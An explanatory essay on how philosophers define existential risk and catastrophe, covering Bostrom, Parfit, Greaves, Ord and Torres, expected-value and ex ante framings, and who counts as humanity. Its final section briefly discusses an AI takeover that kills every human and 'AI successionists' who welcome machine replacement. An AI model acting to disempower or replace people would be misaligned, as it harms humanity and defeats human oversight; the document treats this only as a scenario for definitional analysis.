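# Definitions of Existential Risk and Whether Objections to Them Are Sound

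## What existential risk means and how a concept differs from its definition

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event about as bad for humanity's whole future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence and asteroid impacts. Many who study these risks think they deserve great attention even when their probabilities are small, because so much would be lost.

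The rough idea of existential risk is easy to grasp but hard to state exactly. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that writers differ on what makes an event count as an existential catastrophe. Their disagreements are hard to follow without a few distinctions, starting with one about the word "risk".

### Risk and catastrophe

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings of "risk". One is an unwanted event that may or may not happen, as when a doctor calls lung cancer a risk for smokers. Another is the cause of such an event, which in this example is smoking. A third is the event's probability, and a fourth is that probability multiplied by a measure of the event's severity.

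An existential catastrophe is an event, and an existential risk is the risk that such an event will happen. If astronomers found a very large asteroid that might be on course for Earth, humanity would face an existential risk. An impact that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. If the asteroid passed by, there would have been a risk but no catastrophe.

Specialists also sometimes write "risk" when they mean "catastrophe". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes a paper in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that each global pandemic arising from a certain kind of research has "only a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential risk". Read literally, this means that 9,999 in 10,000 such pandemics would carry no risk of extinction. Beard and colleagues, whom the post also quotes, find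 that implausible because any global pandemic carries at least a small risk of extinction. Presumably Millett and Snyder-Beattie meant that one in ten thousand such pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe. A reader who took the phrase literally would think a catastrophe less likely than they did, because a risk doesn't always lead to a catastrophe.

### Extinction, global catastrophe and what lies between

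A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. There is no sharp threshold, but *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes a loose one from Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. They consider 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage too little and 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars enough, and they deliberately leave the range in between vague. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people would therefore be a global catastrophe, though it would come nowhere near ending the species. An extinction risk is a risk that humanity, or its successors, will cease to exist, for example because an asteroid kills everyone.

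Suppose a nuclear war or a pandemic kills most people, the survivors live at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. Humanity has survived, but this outcome is very different from a disaster that societies recover from in a few decades. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls it "unrecovered collapse" and counts it as an existential catastrophe. He does not treat it as the likely result of a collapse. He writes that one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually, so anyone who takes the scenario seriously must explain why they would not.

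Bostrom's 2002 paper already treated humanity's ability to recover as central. It sorts risks by how many people they affect and by whether they are "endurable" or "terminal". For a single person, the theft of a car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. A life sentence in prison also counts as terminal, although the prisoner survives, because it permanently cuts off most of what that person could have hoped to do. Applying the same test to humanity as a whole, Bostrom considers a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, extremely horrible but endurable.

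An existential catastrophe need not kill many people at all. *Venn diagrams* points to tyrannies that might come to power with little bloodshed, and to societies that settle permanently into a deeply flawed ideology which most of their members like. With global catastrophe measured by deaths and economic damage, as Bostrom and Ćirković measure it, the cases sort like this:

| Case | Global catastrophe | Extinction | Existential catastrophe |
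|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 10 million people and societies recover | Yes | No | No |
| A war destroys civilisation, which never recovers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A permanent worldwide tyranny takes power without bloodshed | No | No | Yes |
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why people wanted a word wider than extinction

Much of the thinking behind the term goes back to a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to consider three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 percent. Parfit held that the difference between the second and third outcomes is very much greater than the difference between the first and second. He supposed that most people would think the opposite, a guess that psychologists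 later tested. That view is correct if one counts only the people who die in the war, because the first difference is then 99 times as large as the second.

His reason is that a war that kills everyone would also eliminate humanity's future, nearly all of which might still happen after a war that kills 99 percent. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If humanity survives, history so far may be a tiny fraction of the whole. Parfit compares the whole possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed (a little over four tenths of a second, if civilisation is five thousand years old and has a billion years to come).

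Parfit thought that two groups with very different values would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would point to the happiness that future people would have had. Others, who care little about that sum and much more about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, would say that the highest achievements in these areas still lie ahead.

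This reasoning depends on the loss of what could have followed, and people can lose that while they are still alive. In Parfit's example, the gap between the two wars depends on what the surviving 1 percent go on to do. It is as wide as he claimed if they rebuild, but most of it closes if their descendants never rebuild and live by subsistence farming until humanity ends. Greaves lists collapse without recovery alongside two other cases that seem similarly bad. In one, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most future people live in very poor conditions. In the other, extreme climate change permanently and greatly reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer.

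This is why people who worried about the long-term future wanted a wider word. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and whose mass surveillance leaves no chance of escape. After thousands of years a supervolcano erupts, harvests fail for decades and nobody survives. Someone who looked only for extinctions would date the disaster to the eruption, although humanity had lost most of what it had to lose when the regime took hold. Bostrom complained in 2013 that most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction. The wider word is also useful to people who do not share Parfit's view. Greaves notes that some philosophers doubt whether extinction would be very bad, or bad at all, and that even they are likely to want a term that covers a permanent tyranny.

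### Expected value

Several definitions of existential catastrophe rely on expected value. To find it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of a long and good future, which we may score at 100, and a 10 percent chance of early extinction, scored at 0. The expected value of the future is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90.

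Then a country builds a new weapon, and the chance of early extinction rises to 30 percent. The expected value of the future falls by 20 points, to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, although nobody has fired the weapon or died. This figure is an average over the possible outcomes, not a forecast, because the future in this example will be worth either 100 or nothing.

The same sum extends over many centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad sets out a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. It assumes that every century of human life has the same value *v*, that the chance of extinction in each century is *r*, and that no other kind of existential catastrophe occurs. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two centuries with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum of *v* times each of these probabilities, which is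 *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20 percent a century, this equals the value of four centuries of human life. At 0.1 percent, it equals the value of 999 centuries. The expected value at stake therefore depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks the coming centuries will be.

### Ex ante and ex post

One can judge an event by the probabilities beforehand (ex ante) or by what in fact follows (ex post). Before the first test of an atomic bomb, there was some concern that the explosion might set off a runaway reaction and ignite the atmosphere. It did not, and physicists now know that it could not have, so ex post the test brought humanity no closer to this disaster. Ex ante, however, there was a risk, because the people involved could not rule the disaster out. Bostrom calls the test the first man-made existential risk for this reason, arguing that it is enough that the outcome had some probability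 given the knowledge of the time.

People do not always use the word "risk" as he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who does not know whether a grass snake is poisonous. It is not, so we would ordinarily say that she runs no risk of being poisoned. When we make a decision, though, only the ex ante judgement is available. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* discusses an engineer whose bridge happens to carry its load. A theory on which the engineer acted rightly because the bridge held may be adequate for judging past actions, but it gives no guidance to someone deciding how to build a bridge.

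Risk, in the sense relevant here, is always judged ex ante, by the prospects at the time. A catastrophe can be judged either ex ante or ex post, by how things turn out. Greaves illustrates the difference with a worldwide totalitarian takeover that seems almost certain to be permanent. Suppose the regime has a 5 percent chance of falling, and the future is worth 100 if it falls and 0 if it lasts. On the day of the takeover, the expected value of the future drops to 5. Suppose the regime then falls after forty years and humanity goes on to flourish. Judged ex ante, the takeover has a strong claim to be an existential catastrophe, since nearly all the expected value had gone. Judged ex post, it was a terrible forty years that made little difference to the value of the whole future. Both judgments use the word "catastrophe" correctly, and definitions of existential catastrophe differ over which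 to adopt.

### Concept, definition, label and rule of action

An objection to "existential risk" can be aimed at the concept, a definition of it, its label, or a rule of action based on it. Poverty illustrates the difference. The concept of poverty is the idea people want to talk about, which is roughly having too little to live decently. A poverty line is a definition, one attempt to state that idea exactly so that a statistician can count the households below a certain income. "Poverty" is the label, and a ministry could change it to "low income" without changing which households are counted. If the ministry decides to spend its housing budget first on the households below the line, that is a rule of action based on the concept.

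A critic who points out that the poverty line ignores differences in rent has found a fault in the definition, but that is not a reason to conclude that nobody is poor. Another critic may accept the count but find the label demeaning. A third may accept the line but want the housing money to go first to families with young children.

The concept of existential risk is the rough idea of extinction or something about as bad for the whole future. The definitions are attempts to make this idea exact. Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of extinction or the lasting loss of potential, Ord in terms of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord in terms of the loss of expected value.

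The label also causes trouble because many people apply it only to extinction. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* finds this the more common usage and cites the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which refers to threats to "the existence of our entire species". The United States Congress also adopted the narrow meaning in a 2022 law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The law reserves "existential risk" for possible outcomes in which humans die out, and gives "global catastrophic risk" a separate, much broader definition. An American official and a philosopher could therefore disagree about whether a permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe while agreeing on every fact and value involved.

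Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is a poor name for cases that are not obviously about the existence of anything. She replies that if the complaint is right, it is a reason to rename the broader concept, which would still need a definition. She adds that one could also say the existence of a flourishing future is at stake. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise anyone who means only extinction to say "extinction risk", since everyone understands that term.

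The best-known rule of action based on the concept of existential risk is Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. People can use the concept without accepting the rule. Thorstad, for example, argues at length that reducing existential risk may be far less valuable than many of Parfit's followers believe, but he uses Bostrom's definition of existential risk, quoted word for word.

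## What a definition of existential risk should achieve

Whether a definition is faulty depends partly on its purpose. A dictionary is wrong to leave out the usual meaning of "holiday", but a contract can give the word an unusual meaning as long as the people who sign it can see the clause. It therefore helps to settle what kind of definition of existential risk people want before testing the candidates.

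### Reporting, stipulating and explicating

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* distinguishes several kinds of definition. A descriptive definition tries to match how people already use a word, so a mismatch counts against it. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning to a word. For example, the article invents the word "raimex" to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, so nobody could object that raimexes are really something else.

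The United States Congress stipulated a meaning for "existential risk" in its 2022 law. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, also stipulates one. It cites Bostrom's wider definition but states that it will use the term only for scenarios that relate to extinction. Readers who notice this statement will not misunderstand the review, but it has no bearing on what anyone else should mean by the term. Reporting how people use the term would not help much either. They seem to use it more often for extinction alone, so an accurate report might leave out permanent tyranny and unrecovered collapse, the outcomes that made philosophers want a wider term.

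Philosophers who define existential risk are mostly doing what Rudolf Carnap called explication, which he described as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). They keep the central uses of the old concept and decide what to do with the rest. For example, the everyday concept of fish once included whales, but biologists reclassified them because this was useful for research. The objection that people had always called whales fish would be right about usage, but it would not show that the biology was wrong.

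The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, explains that Carnap wanted an explication to be exact, fruitful, simple and similar to the concept it replaces. Similarity means that the new concept can replace the old one in the context that matters, though the two may differ considerably elsewhere. Science became more exact when it moved from "warm" to "warmer than" and then to a temperature in degrees. A fruitful concept helps people to state laws or to connect a subject with established theories. Simplicity comes last, as a way to choose between explications that are otherwise equally good. All four are matters of degree, and Carnap saw no need to explicate a concept that was already exact enough for the purpose at hand.

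One concept can also have several good explications. Carnap found two ideas in scientists' claims that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H. E may make H probable, so that P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold. Or E may only raise the probability of H, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). If a positive test raises the chance that a patient has a rare disease from 1 to 10 percent, it supports the diagnosis without making it likely. "Existential catastrophe" may similarly cover two concepts, an ex ante one for people deciding what to prevent and an ex post one for people looking back. Greaves prefers an ex ante definition but considers an ex post one reasonable too.

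The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept in this way changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once someone states them exactly. His reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose a government asks how likely an existential catastrophe is this century, and means to include permanent tyranny, but its advisers define the term as extinction because extinction is easier to model. Their answer will be exact, but it will leave out the risk of permanent tyranny. Carnap's demand that the new concept be similar to the old one guards against this, which is why a definition of existential risk has to stay close to the cases people already have in mind.

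### What people ask of a definition

Greaves starts from such cases. She wants one definition that covers both extinction and the similarly bad outcomes short of it, so that people can discuss them together. It also has to exclude disasters from which humanity recovers. Testing such a definition is harder than for most concepts, because nobody can point to a clear past example of an existential catastrophe, so the test cases are nearly all imaginary. *Definitions* distinguishes a definition with no actual counterexamples from one with no possible counterexamples. Neither standard quite suits existential risk, because the first is too easy to meet when there are hardly any actual cases, and the second would let a bizarre thought experiment refute a definition that classifies every realistic danger correctly. A counterexample should count for more the more likely it is to happen.

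People also need to apply the definition beforehand, since they want to prevent these events. This requirement is fairly modest, because they only need to be able to estimate the probability from the evidence they have at the time. Under an ex post definition, whether a global tyranny counts depends on whether it lasts, and nobody can be certain of that when it has just seized power. Greaves accepts this, but points out that reducing the chance of such a takeover would still count as reducing existential risk.

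Those who make such estimates want exactness above all. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, explains why in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), a summary of his reply to a survey of estimates. He treats an existential catastrophe as an event whose severity exceeds some minimum. To find its probability, one has to estimate both how likely a disaster such as nuclear war is and how likely it is to be that severe. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of nuclear war this century, and that such a war would have a 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If the minimum is the collapse of civilisation, the probability of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is

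0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2 percent.

If the minimum is extinction, the probability is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent. Two analysts who agreed on everything except the definition would publish figures that differ by a factor of twenty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly separates irreversible collapse, permanent human disempowerment and extinction, and warns that estimates with different endpoints or time horizons cannot be directly combined.

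However, an exact definition will not produce agreement by itself. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020), the survey by Beard, Rowe and Fox to which Baum replied, describes two teams that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research. Their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. A factor of twenty is small by comparison. Baum adds that numbers matter only when they affect a decision. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, so the decision to take it does not require an exact threshold.

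Many writers also want a definition that people with different values can share. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value, where "value" stands for whatever we care about and want in the world. A utilitarian and an admirer of the arts can therefore use the same definition, though they may disagree about which events it describes. Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that any definition based on loss of value ties the field to a particular group's values.

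Finally, a definition should match what readers expect the term to mean. Cotton-Barratt and Ord like the definition by extinction partly because it is easy to understand, though they think it is too narrow. They call "existential risk" jargon.

### Arepo's four requirements

The fullest list of demands on the wording comes from Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*. Longtermists are people who give great weight to the long-term future, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk. Arepo thinks that their vocabulary grew up haphazardly and now steers them towards old rules of thumb and away from calculating expected value. For subjects that suit such calculations, he asks for as many as possible of the following:

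1. The key concepts have well-defined formal relationships to one another.
2. Separate categories mark differences in kind, as between plants and animals, and not differences of amount, as between hills and mountains.
3. The language is as close as possible to natural use.
4. The language is precise and does not call up ideas that the definition does not intend.

Extinction easily meets Arepo's requirement of a difference in kind, because either there are people or there are not. "Unrecoverable" meets it less clearly, because the chance of recovery after a collapse might be 1 percent, 10 percent or 60 percent. Arepo sees little reason to draw a sharp line anywhere in this range and would rather estimate the chances directly. But a line across a continuous range can still be useful, as a poverty line is. Arepo's requirement is a good reason to distrust such a line when two cases fall just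 on either side of it, but not to do without lines altogether.

His complaint about unintended ideas is harder to answer. On some broad definitions, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived happily on Earth until the sun died and never settled other stars. That might be an enormous loss compared with what was possible, but people alive at the time might notice nothing wrong, and few readers would take "catastrophe" to include a long and happy history.

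### Descriptive and evaluative definitions

An evaluative definition, such as "the loss of most of the future's value", uses notions such as good or value. A descriptive definition, such as "the extinction of humanity", does not. Greaves notes that the definition doesn't have to mention badness just because people discuss existential catastrophes for how bad they would be. Similarly, seismologists measure the magnitude of earthquakes without measuring harm, even though earthquakes interest us largely because of the harm they do.

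Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to Greaves, in correspondence, that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. One possible reason is that it might make existential risk easier to discuss in settings that discourage openly evaluative language, especially scientific ones. The other is that descriptive and evaluative definitions work differently when people disagree about values.

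Greaves doubts that either reason is enough. She suggests that scientists can use an evaluative concept to choose what to study. Once they have decided that a permanent tyranny built on artificial intelligence would be terrible, for instance, they can investigate how one might arise without making further value judgements. As for disagreement, suppose one person thinks extinction would be a disaster and another thinks it would be no loss. If they define existential catastrophe as extinction, they agree about which events count but disagree about how bad those events are. If they define it as something extremely bad, they disagree instead about whether extinction counts. Greaves finds neither definition clearly better for discussion.

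The descriptive definition is better, though, when people want to estimate a probability together, because they will at least be estimating the same thing. When they are deciding what to prevent, the evaluative definition may be better, since agreeing that an event is an existential catastrophe then includes agreeing that it matters.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) take a descriptive approach in *Climate Endgame*. They call the usual definition by loss of human potential "deeply ambiguous" and not a solid foundation for scientific inquiry. They argue that it would first require a society to specify its long-term values, and that studying how humanity might die out does not require this. They instead offer working definitions of other terms. Extinction risk is the probability of human extinction within a given period. Global catastrophic risk is the probability of losing a quarter of the world's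 population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. They acknowledge that the figure of a quarter is partly arbitrary and intend it as a rough guide.

Researchers can work with these definitions, but a permanent tyranny that came to power without bloodshed would meet neither of them. This supports Greaves's complaint that the only purely descriptive definitions of existential catastrophe available, those by extinction, are too narrow. The terms in *Climate Endgame* also depend on values more than they appear to, since someone had to decide to count deaths and damage to food supplies but not, say, the loss of political freedom. Kemp and colleagues write that illness and cultural and economic loss also need considering.

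A middle course, which Greaves calls "going descriptive", is to start with an evaluative definition and add descriptive conditions that pick out the cases of real concern. In her deliberately unrealistic example, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in unrelieved torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as large as it would be from extinction, so a definition based on expected value alone would count this as an existential catastrophe. The dangers that actually worry people would lower the value of the whole future, not just of one period, so Greaves adds the condition that the loss must be permanent.

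The extra word makes the definition more informative but narrower and more complex. Including it also relies on a judgement about which dangers are realistic. Anyone who thinks brief but immense suffering is a serious possibility has reason to leave the word out.

The same division between description and evaluation arose in the debate between Baum and his critics. In their survey, Beard and colleagues deliberately took a very broad view of existential risk, including extinction, the collapse of civilisation and any major catastrophe commonly associated with them. Baum read them as setting the minimum severity at collapse. He objected that most of the studies they surveyed do not estimate the chance of anything that severe, and so do not measure existential catastrophe as the survey defines it. Beard and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, warning that some of their figures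 do not specify how severe the event would be.

Beard, Rowe and Fox welcomed most of Baum's reply, but one of their concerns was that terms like "existential catastrophe" can be both normative and non-normative (roughly, evaluative and descriptive). This ambiguity affects Baum's own approach. If severity means the number of deaths or the failure of certain institutions, whether an event passes the minimum severity is a question of fact. If it means how bad the outcome would be, two analysts could agree on every detail of a war's aftermath and still disagree about whether the war was an existential catastrophe. Authors who give a probability therefore need to say how they define severity and what minimum they use.

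### Where the criteria conflict

A broader definition of existential risk is often less exact. Beard and colleagues took a broad view, which allowed them to review 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard, many of which a survey of extinction estimates would have left out. As a result, the 67 figures do not all measure the same thing.

The conflict also arises within a single definition. A definition that includes outcomes short of extinction has to specify how bad they must be. Greaves requires the loss of a "large fraction" of expected value and suggests that 90 percent would be a reasonable reading, but so would 50 percent. An event that destroyed 70 percent would then be an existential catastrophe only on the 50 percent reading. She considers this vagueness desirable because the concept is vague in the same way. *Life-Suspending Technologies, Cryonics, and Catastrophic Risks* (2024)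 sets no threshold. It describes existential risks as risks of outcomes near the upper limit in scope, magnitude and duration, and relies on readers' intuitions to decide which outcomes qualify. This is precise enough for philosophical discussion, but not for estimating a probability.

One could try to make a definition both broad and exact by listing the outcomes that count as existential catastrophes, such as extinction, a collapse after which industry does not return for 10,000 years, or a tyranny that rules everyone for 1,000 years. Analysts could use such a list, but the numbers would be arbitrary, and the list would miss any danger its author had not thought of. This second weakness is serious because new technologies keep creating new dangers.

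Exactness also conflicts with plain language, as Arepo expects it usually will. Greaves's preferred definition is a single sentence, which says that an event is an existential catastrophe if it brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. To make this exact, she needs three technical notes to fix the meaning of "fraction", "brings about" and the probabilities involved. Few people outside philosophy could follow the definition with those notes.

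A familiar word can also mislead readers when it is given an exact meaning. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues use "global decimation risk" for the chance of losing at least 10 percent of the world's population, along with severe disruption of critical systems. This follows the old sense of "decimate", to kill one in ten. Greaves, however, writes of a nuclear war that "decimates" humanity and leaves a massively reduced population, which is how most people now use the word. A reader with her usage in mind would take the threshold to be far higher than 10 percent.

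Cotton-Barratt and Ord deal with this conflict by recommending "extinction risk" wherever it will do and keeping their expected-value definition for unusual scenarios in which the simpler term would mislead. This works as long as writers notice when they move from one kind of case to the other. If an author reports the probability of extinction and then argues from everything humanity could lose, including its freedom, readers can miss that the subject has changed.

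### A checklist

Because the criteria conflict, a definition that does badly on one of them may still be the best available for its purpose. The following questions apply to any definition of existential risk:

- Does it cover extinction, unrecovered collapse and permanent tyranny, and leave out disasters from which humanity recovers? If it gets a case wrong, could that case realistically happen?
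- Can people estimate the probability of such an event beforehand, from the evidence they have at the time?
- Is it exact enough for the job? A numerical estimate needs a threshold, while a general discussion may not.
- Can people with different values use it? If so, will they agree about which events count, or only about how bad such events are?
- Would someone who saw only the words guess roughly the right meaning?

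## Definitions by extinction, and who counts as humanity

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Greaves starts from this definition and finds that it needs several changes before it describes even the extinctions that people worry about.

### Repairing the simple definition

Her first repair is to require that the extinction be premature. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, because the universe will one day be unable to support life. If people lasted as long as physics allows, their end would not be a disaster that anyone could have prevented.

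The word "premature" leaves some room for argument. The brightening sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years, according to *Extinction of the human species*. If humanity survived until then and died out, its end would seem premature only if people could have moved elsewhere. Whether an extinction is premature thus depends partly on what people could have done instead. This makes no difference for the dangers of the next few centuries, since any extinction that soon would be premature.

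The definition also needs repair where it refers to the species, because our descendants might evolve so far that biologists would put them in a new one. *Homo sapiens* would then no longer exist, even if nobody had died early. Greaves does not think this alone is cause for concern. She takes the same view of replacement by genetically enhanced people, artificial intelligence or a rival species, as long as the newcomers have what makes humans special from an impartial point of view. One such property, she says, is sentience, since humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most other animals. The other is intelligence, which has allowed humans to increase their population and living standards through technology, and gives them alone a realistic prospect of settling other planets.

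This suggests replacing "the human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth", but "on Earth" is wrong too. If the Earth became uninhabitable after people had built equally good settlements on other planets, it would not matter that they no longer lived on Earth. But if "on Earth" were deleted, an alien civilisation in a distant galaxy would count as survival even if everyone from Earth had died. Greaves is interested in how much value is lost, not in what share of the universe's value it makes up, so the aliens' survival would not make the loss any smaller.

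She defines an event as an existential catastrophe if and only if it is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

These repairs do not settle how few people must be left. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts humanity as extinct only when every member of *Homo sapiens* has disappeared, so a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct. RAND (2024), in a risk assessment for the United States government, notes that some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out nerve agent attacks, hoped to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. Had it succeeded, humanity would have survived under the first definition but might have been extinct under the second. A population that small might well die out, but it might also recover, and it would be odd to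 call a growing population extinct. It seems better to treat a fall below 5,000 as a likely cause of extinction.

### Successors and strangers

In a 2015 article for IEET, the philosopher Émile Torres tested the definitions on two hypothetical successors to *Homo sapiens*. In the first case, natural selection turns humans over millions of years into a species that is wiser, fitter, more intelligent and more altruistic. If existential catastrophe means the end of *Homo sapiens*, this improvement counts as an existential catastrophe. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction, and Greaves's repaired definition solves it.

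In the second case, scientists upload the mind of a religious extremist to a computer, where it copies itself many times. The copies share the extremist's beliefs and soon become far more intelligent than any human. They destroy humanity, then settle the cosmos and live happily from then on. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived, and so has sentient life if the copies are conscious, so no existential catastrophe has occurred on Greaves's definition by extinction. Torres, who raised the case against Bostrom's similar wording, thinks an existential catastrophe clearly has occurred, and calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction.

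The definition does not make the killing acceptable, since the murder of eight billion people would be a global catastrophe on any account. The question is whether the future has been lost as well. In Torres's story the society of exterminating fanatics does live well, so doubt that it would is no reason to think the future has been lost. Anyone who accepts the story and still thinks so must care about the survival of humans in particular, not only about how many good lives there will be. That view is coherent, but it conflicts with the impartial standpoint from which Greaves made her repairs.

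Torres tentatively suggests defining the victims as the present population "or any future population that we care about". This gives the result Torres wants in both cases, but only for readers who react as Torres does. Someone who would be glad to see the uploaded minds take over could apply the same definition and reach the opposite conclusion.

In a passage from *The Precipice* that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord stipulates that "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. He focuses on humans, though he does not think only they count, because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If they fail, he says, the capacity to push the world towards what is best or just will vanish. His test is moral agency, while Greaves's is sentience and intelligence. Among the animals now on Earth, only humans pass either test, but a machine that weighed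 moral reasons and felt nothing could pass Ord's and fail Greaves's.

Both tests help answer another of Torres's questions, whether "intelligent life" would survive a volcanic winter that killed all humans but spared the chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are surely intelligent to some degree, but they would not count as humanity in Ord's sense, because we did not give rise to them and, as far as we know, they do not respond to moral argument. They also lack the intelligence Greaves has in mind, the kind that produces advanced technology.

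Moral agents might also arise independently of us. Michael Aird, who wrote the post for Convergence Analysis, says that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans die out or leave for other planets, or that there might be intelligent aliens. Bostrom says that the fate of a substitute species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Yet such a species would be intelligent and would originate on Earth, so the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" seems to include it. Aird therefore prefers to speak of humanity "or its descendants". Greaves's definition has the same weakness, although the new species might not appear for many millions of years.

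The table compares the three readings of "humanity":

| What happens | Has *Homo sapiens* ended? | Has Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life ended? | Has humanity ended, in Ord's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans evolve into a wiser species | Yes | No | No |
| Conscious uploaded minds kill all humans and prosper | Yes | No | Not if they are moral agents |
| A machine that responds to moral reasons but feels nothing outlives everyone | Yes | Yes | No |
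| Humans die out and another intelligent species later evolves on Earth | Yes | Only for a time | Yes |

Aird also considers counting all value in the universe, whoever creates it, but rejects this because it has strange implications. For instance, human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe if aliens were going to do just as well without us. Under his own wording, however, an existential catastrophe might in theory not be very bad, because other beings could later make good use of "our part" of the universe. This qualifies Greaves's point about aliens, since a civilisation that later settles the stars we would have settled might make up for some of the loss, while one that stays in its own galaxy would not. Aird doubts that this possibility should much affect how highly we value reducing existential risk.

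### Replacement by artificial intelligence

The choice of who counts as humanity has practical consequences for work on artificial intelligence. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that an AI takeover could kill every human without ending the civilisation that humans began, because the machines would carry it on. Someone who aimed only at that civilisation's survival would therefore not be led to work on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), which Ord ranks as the highest priority of all.

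Greaves's definition gives a different result if the machines are not sentient, since intelligent, sentient life would then have ended. If they are sentient, it would have survived. Two people who agree about how likely a takeover is could therefore disagree about how likely extinction is if they disagree about whether machines can be sentient.

Even sentience is only a rough guide to what Greaves cares about, a long future containing many beings with good lives. She notes that a machine without feelings might replace humanity and then create many such beings. If these beings were sentient but not intelligent, the takeover would be an existential catastrophe under her definition by extinction, although by her own reasoning it need not be one.

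Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) uses the term "AI successionists" for people who see AI as "our rightful heir", even if humans go extinct. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), some of them oppose the torment and destruction of humans but are open to digital species taking our place. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides a second group, who want transformed versions of human beings, such as uploaded minds, to supersede the biological species, rather than separate machines. Either plan could end *Homo sapiens*, but neither would end Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life if the successors were conscious.

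It is also unclear whether a person could survive being uploaded. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* argues that nobody could, because a computer could run two copies of a mind and one self cannot be in two places at once. If that is right, everyone would be dead in a world where everyone had been uploaded. Greaves's definition would not count this as extinction, as long as the copies were conscious.

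Other proposals preserve much less. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, includes the idea that AI-led missions could leave human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule. A capsule is neither intelligent nor sentient, so humanity would be extinct on all three readings unless someone used the DNA to bring people back.

RAND reports similar disagreements about people who live entirely underground, or who have lost their free will to a powerful manipulator. Some would say humanity continues wherever there is a causal or genealogical link to people today. Others require meaningful agency, life on this planet, or a bodily existence within a recognisable human culture. The law behind RAND's assessment refers only to "human extinction" without defining it, and RAND did not choose between the interpretations. It considered well-being and the stability of institutions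 as well as deaths, which is a sensible way to survey dangers but does not establish which outcomes count as extinction.

### What extinction leaves out

A definition by extinction leaves out disasters that people survive, however broadly one reads "humanity". In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example, a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and thousands of years later a supervolcano ruins the harvests and everyone dies. By then the regime has already done most of the damage. Anyone guided by the definition would prepare for the eruption, even though stopping the takeover mattered far more.

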